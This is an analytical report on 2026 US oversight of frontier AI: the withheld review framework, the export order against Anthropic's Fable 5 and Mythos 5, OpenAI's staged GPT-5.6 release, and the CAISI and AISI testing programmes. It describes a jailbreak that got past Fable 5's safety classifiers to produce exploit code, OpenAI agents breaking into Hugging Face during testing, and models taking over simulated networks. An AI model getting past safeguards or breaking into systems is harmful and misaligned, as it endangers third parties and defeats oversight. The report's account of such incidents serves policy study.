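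Leaving out open models is the most consequential choice in the reported text. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Yet review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The exclusion does less harm while open models trail the best closed ones by several months, since the government will usually have examined a closed model with similar abilities first. It would matter a great deal if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the briefing, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the text.

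The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, according to a later Axios report. This gap became obvious after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July. A review that starts shortly before release could easily miss such incidents, because they happen while the developer is still training and testing the model. People involved in the discussions said it was also unsettled how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. A White House official replied that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

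### Objections from left and right

At first the White House gave no reason for withholding the framework. The official who confirmed its completion said only that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Officials also told companies about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

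Semafor reported that companies were worried that firms outside the briefings would not opt in to the unpublished framework, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

*The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the fullest argument against secrecy. Londoño argues that model evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If outsiders can't see the criteria, the evaluators or the results, the public has to trust the White House and the companies, and approvals or refusals could reflect political favour. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim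 would still be liable for harm if the government had approved its model.

He goes too far in concluding that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. The order's main stated purpose is to protect computer networks, and a private review can still find a dangerous ability in time to warn hospitals and banks. His point about favouritism is stronger, because the framework also governs who gets early access to a valuable product. Officials also restricted publication outside the framework, telling CAISI to pause public reports on its own model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

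On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and R Street, along with Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. These four agree on little else in AI policy. The coalition thanked the administration for its work and accepted that some portions might have to be withheld for security or confidentiality, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the review's standards, requirements, structure and operation.

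The coalition's most specific complaint was that rules only the largest companies have seen could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Gold (2026) confirms in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had mostly left such developers out of the discussions. The exclusion of open models weakens this complaint somewhat, since developers outside the review avoid its delays, but they may still lose customers to rivals who can cite a government review. The coalition also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules for frontier models.

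### The government's reasons, and signs of use

Protect Democracy requested the text and related records on 7 August under the US Freedom of Information Act, and sued four agencies on 1 September. It argued that companies left out of the process could not find out why, and that independent evaluators could not tell whether the government was testing for the kind of failure seen in the Hugging Face break-in. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

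The refusal came on 30 October in a letter and an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes in detail. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and released none of them, even in part. They withheld the framework itself on three grounds: national security, a 2015 law that protects shared cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and internal advice. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

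The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this material secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services could learn from a published benchmark what the NSA can and cannot detect. Attackers seeking access to the model could use a list of trusted partners to choose which organisations to break into. This route is realistic, since forum users have already reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

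These reasons apply to the benchmark and the names of partners, but not obviously to the definition of a covered model, the steps of a review, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis of the programme. The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The exemption for internal advice also seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already shown to a group of companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

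The index also contains the best public evidence that officials have used the process. It lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. The earliest messages are dated five weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules. The latest suggest the process was operating in mid-September. The index does not show which models were involved, how many organisations officials approved or whether they rejected any.

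The agencies said they withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. If so, developers probably propose their own customers and officials decide whom to clear. This process would be quick and would fit the order's call for joint selection. It would also favour organisations that already buy from a large AI company over unpaid maintainers of open-source software, who may have no commercial relationship with one.

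The administration has since focused publicly on the voluntary Accord it signed with six companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called corporate "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that when officials met the signatories on 3 December, they announced deadlines concerning the companies' own controls and auditors. The article mentions neither the review framework nor any plan to publish it.

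## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

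### The eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and passed certain requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

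Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved the launch. These accounts could all be true, since officials may have approved the launch and changed their minds after hearing from Amazon. But neither side has published the messages that would show whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw first.

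Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's nationality. Many business customers had also built the models into internal tools and automated agents, so they would have had to know the nationality of every employee whose requests could reach the models.

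On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including about the order's legal basis, the technical evidence, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, some of whose staff were Canadians working in Canada, sued on 23 June.

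Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under export control.

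The second letter changed how the order worked. On paper, the first letter restricted only foreigners, so an American company with an all-American staff needed no licence. The annex was in practice a list of approved customers, and an American company that was not on it still had no access.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic announced the withdrawal in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Export law did not require this coordination, since Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share the model.

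### The powers cited in the letter

Commerce did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, so we know which legal provisions it cites. The evidence behind the order is unknown, and accounts of why officials acted rely on leaks, interviews and later testimony.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, normally requires a licence under the Export Administration Regulations based on a product's classification on its control list. Neither Anthropic model had a classification that required a licence, so BIS imposed the requirement by sending the company an "is informed" letter.

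One of the two powers the letter cited is section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item or obtain it from someone else. According to the Harvard Law Review, this section concerns users from specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

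The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order required Anthropic to get a licence to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders).

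BIS's earlier letters covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and usually targeted sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had never issued a letter this broad.

The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered at a July hearing, saying that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters do not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letters, but that does not clearly settle what the 2018 Act required. If the Act's process also applies to interim controls, Commerce did not follow it.

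### Why using a hosted model is hard to call an export

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control in a hosted model such as Fable 5: its weights, its answers, and its use.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them has the technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic. Commerce also had no working classification for them. The Harvard Law Review treats the AI Diffusion Rule's category for weights, 4E091, as having ended with the rule. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that BIS does not enforce it. On either account, the category had no effect in June, and even in full force it would have covered the transfer of weights, not conversations with the model.

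The restriction on staff could also keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they were supposed to repair. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a rule locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, the exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees came only after two weeks, and only for Mythos 5.

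The second possibility is to control the models' answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so if a foreign user got a model to produce the design of an advanced radar component, that answer might be a controlled export. This theory has some force, and it avoids the question of whether the user received the model. But the Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter names the two models as the controlled items and does not mention any class of answers. Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with controlled equipment, so to justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the few controlled answers.

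That leaves use of the model, which the order stopped in practice. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so appears to be in the same position as a foreign customer renting computing power from an American data centre.

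The government could reply by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This transfers some of the model's ability even though the weights stay where they are. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is reasonable but not decisive, because distillation may be a more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reverse engineering is to copy a program. Distillation would justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian employee of a legal-technology company from asking a single question.

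Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument that the government may control a model, but it doesn't show that using a model amounts to exporting it. Many members of Congress seem to have thought that existing law did not go that far. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

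Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, argued that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access. If it didn't, Anthropic shut down more than the law required. But Anthropic had ninety minutes to decide and faced a threat of prosecution, so it was unlikely to test that reading. The letter of 26 June suggests that Commerce did mean to cover use, since the organisations it listed were customers of a hosted service. No court decided the question because Legion dropped its lawsuit.

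### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick's letter expressed concern that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and did not mention a jailbreak. The two explanations fit together if officials thought foreign intelligence services could use whatever bypass Amazon had found, but the letter does not make that argument. Gizmodo reports another possible motive, an earlier worry that entities connected to China had gained access to Mythos. Sacks gave the most alarming public description of the flaw, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

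On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Its fuller account of 30 June acknowledged the case in which Fable 5 had produced exploit code. By then, Anthropic had tried to reproduce the results. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

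If these results are right, the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not already get. Anthropic ran its own tests, but the models it used were on the market, so the government could easily have repeated the tests. The security experts who signed the open letter also said they regularly used other models for this kind of work.

The comparison does not show how far the technique could have gone. Someone who gets past a safeguard to find easy flaws might also be able to find hard ones, and Fable 5's underlying model was better at finding those than its competitors were. Anthropic's safeguards use smaller AI systems called classifiers to watch each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a margin around the truly dangerous ones. Anthropic said Amazon's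 technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

A universal jailbreak would be much more serious, since it would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5, although the US government, Britain's AISI and other testers had together spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the launch. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

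The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. The government may have had evidence that the technique worked on harder targets, but it has not published any. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job.

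### The repairs and the promises

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that would block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It said the classifier stopped the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop others. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

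CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the tests, not a published CAISI finding. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the centre Kessler named as the department's assessor thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards, and Kessler did not say what it had concluded before 12 June.

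Lutnick's letter of 30 June based the withdrawal on three undertakings. Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of its own:

- Designated government partners would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff would help with the testing.
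- Anthropic would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June executive order.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Much of this extended existing work, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. The main change was that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion in its lawsuit, but its description of the letter is credible because the quoted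 text contains none of these protections. Kessler made the wider threat explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's route.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first of these. If the scale had been agreed before June, both sides would have had something specific to argue about. It would not have settled what score justifies taking a model off the market, and companies that sell models should not be the only ones to decide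 that.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with another part of the administration. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

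The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond. She also noted that the government had kept discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

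A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said the statute before them concerned Anthropic's conduct and did not require a bad motive. They said they did not disagree with the conclusions of the California case.

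Neither court considered the June export order. Lin's ruling makes retaliation by Commerce easier to believe, because she found that other officials had retaliated only months earlier, but it is not evidence of what Lutnick intended. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

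Other facts suggest the order was not a vendetta. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered. Commerce negotiated almost daily and lifted the controls within three weeks. In late June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so it was worried about more than one company. That was a request, however, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

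A difference in capability could also have been a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5, because bypassing a model's safeguards is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Officials could have defended the order on this ground by publishing a comparison of the two models, or at least by saying they had made one. The House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and Kessler's testimony did not identify one.

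The evidence that the order was retaliation is circumstantial, but the evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger. Models that could reproduce the demonstrated behaviour stayed on sale throughout, and Commerce gave no public reason for the difference. The administration's demands on Anthropic were also hard to reconcile. The Pentagon had punished the company for limiting the military's use of Claude too much, and Commerce then acted because Fable's limits were too weak. A government can want both an unrestricted military model and a tightly restricted public one. But the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic's limits on principle while Commerce relied on the company to strengthen them, so the two agencies needed a common policy, and they do not seem to have had one.

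Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw a different inconsistency. In *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), he calls the order "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it cut off everyone abroad, including allies, from Anthropic's models.

### The comparison with encryption

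The United States had tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. For much of the 1990s, companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, because the government feared that foreign adversaries would use it to hide their communications. Americans could use the same software freely at home. Some companies sold weaker versions abroad instead. But programs such as PGP, which encrypts email, spread over the internet anyway, and foreign programmers wrote their own encryption software. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

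The episode supports Loveless's point that export law can cover something as intangible as code. It also shows that such controls lose much of their value when foreigners can get a substitute. Open-weight AI models could be such substitutes. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after Lutnick's letter, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as a response to the order. A frontier model takes much longer than a day to build, so the order can at most have affected when and how Z.ai advertised the model. Whether GLM-5.2 was a real substitute depends on how well it could do the work people wanted Fable 5 for, not just on its free licence.

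The comparison with 1990s encryption controls fails on copying, which was the most important issue then. Reddie contrasts software that people can download and pass on with a hosted model. American officials could not take back a copy of PGP once someone abroad had it, whereas Fable 5 disappeared for every user within hours. Controls on a hosted model are therefore much easier to enforce than controls on encryption were, and they do more damage to people who depend on the model.

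The legal arguments differ as well. The best-known challenger in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish his own encryption code, and judges agreed that source code was a form of speech. Anthropic does not want to publish Fable's code or weights, so a free-speech challenge to the June order would have to rest on the model's answers and users' right to receive them. Legion made a similar argument in its complaint, calling the outputs "informational materials". Congress protects such materials in the statute behind many US sanctions, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations have no equivalent limit. The review does consider the regulations' exemption for software that is already public a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence is stronger for Fable 5, which the public could use, than for Mythos 5, but weaker for both than for PGP because Anthropic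 had kept the weights secret.

The encryption rules were also public and applied to the whole industry. Companies could design products to comply with them and spend years lobbying and suing to change them. In June 2026, Anthropic learned of the government's requirements from a private letter, and its competitors learned of them from the press.

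## GPT-5.6 and the American and British testing institutes

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House also intervened in OpenAI's next launch, this time with a request rather than an order. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else got access on 9 July.

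### The GPT-5.6 preview

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already been previewing the model to officials for a month.

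OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The criteria for approving customers were unclear. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described a simple procedure in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

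Caution had some technical basis. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the largest, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, and used about a third as many tokens. If Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview, there was a case for restricting Sol too. But Sol fell below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own.

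The preview also covered Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model that was already generally available. If the two are also about equally good at hacking, holding Terra back would have protected very little. It is unclear whether officials wanted all three sizes restricted or OpenAI preferred to launch them together.

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required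 or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

### How the request compared with an order

The official was right about the law. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary review, which the agencies had not finished designing, and no known licence requirement covered GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known rule.

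The official's account fits the general release better than it fits the preview. On 25 June, the government began sending messages that cleared trusted partners for early access. Some of these messages may concern Mythos 5, but the dates fit GPT-5.6.

In most respects OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic. It faced no ninety-minute deadline or threat of prosecution, and it proposed which customers would get access. Its users waited thirteen days for a new product, while Anthropic's users lost one they had built into their work. But under the request, OpenAI started with only about 20 companies, on the same day the Commerce Department let more than 100 US institutions return to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

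Critics can also examine the legal basis of an order. Commerce had to cite specific regulations in its letter to Anthropic, so lawyers could argue about whether those regulations covered a hosted model. The request to OpenAI cited no known legal authority. On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators asked the administration what authority it relied on when it sought changes to a model, formally or informally, while raising the prospect of export controls. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

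It is hard to know how much that prospect influenced OpenAI. The company called its decision voluntary, and it had another reason to cooperate, since it was helping officials design the review process for future models. But at the time, a government order was keeping its main competitor's best public model off the market, so officials would hardly have needed to state the threat.

Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball as saying that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. That describes the effect on customers well, but under a formal licensing scheme OpenAI would have known what it had to prove and would usually have been able to appeal a refusal.

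### What the testing agreements provide

Officials can make such a request only if they know about a model before its launch. Voluntary testing agreements are one way they find out. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to new models and provided for joint work on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

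On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise block. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

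Neither announcement mentions a right to publish results or delay a launch. If testers find a dangerous ability, they can tell the developer and other agencies, and NIST expects the information to lead to "voluntary product improvements". A developer that disagrees can release the model anyway. Officials who want to stop the release need another power, such as export control.

The testers may have little say even when the government acts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. It also describes CAISI's role in the GPT-5.6 decisions as peripheral. That is compatible with Axios's account, since CAISI could have tested the model while more senior officials made the decisions.

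Developers could find the agreements less attractive if they conclude that showing officials a model early makes officials more likely to ask for a delay. There was no sign of this in July, when Google said it had given the government a new cyber model before release.

### CAISI and AISI compared

Britain's AISI does similar work with far more money. The two institutes compare as follows:

| | CAISI, United States | AISI, Britain |
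|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Leadership | No permanent head since July 2026 | Chief executive Henry de Zoete |
| Position | Part of the Commerce Department; staff recently asked to report informally to the White House | Government organisation; its technology chief also advises the prime minister |
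| Publication | Mostly halted in June 2026 | Publishes results on American and Chinese models |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The range for AISI's funding is an estimate based on two ratios. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) puts CAISI's $10 million allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer, which also counts the loan, says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The two ratios give similar figures for AISI's funding.

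CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, lists the changes in a letter to the commerce secretary. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed in April after four days as head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent head.

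Citing two anonymous former officials, the same report describes the new link to the White House. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. AISI is also close to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ has served as its interim director. But because AISI publishes much of its work, outsiders are more likely to notice if politics affects its results.

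CAISI lost most of that protection in June, when officials told it to stop publishing its reports. The officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* story. Later that month, his office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. CAISI's tests of the model remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what officials learned between 26 June and 9 July, or whether the delay made anyone safer.

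The halt drew criticism from both parties. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd asked it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Publication had been slow before June as well. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

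The developers' documents suggest that AISI's extra resources matter. Transformer found that the safety documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect, because the companies chose what to include and would presumably have left out anything CAISI found in classified work.

### AISI's first simulated networks

AISI's most informative hacking tests use "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

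| Model | Results published | Complete takeovers | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | Not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

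Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In the same April tests, it solved 73% of expert-level exercises in individual hacking skills. No model had completed any exercise at that level a year earlier. It failed at a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI reported in May that the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

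Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they have no defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The Last Ones also contains a route to the target that was built in deliberately. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones in testing, although AISI had switched off safeguards for the tests that the public versions had.

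### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI tested the model's hacking ability together and released preliminary results on 23 July, so the June halt on CAISI's reports was not complete. The test was AISI's first separate assessment of a Chinese model, according to Just Security.

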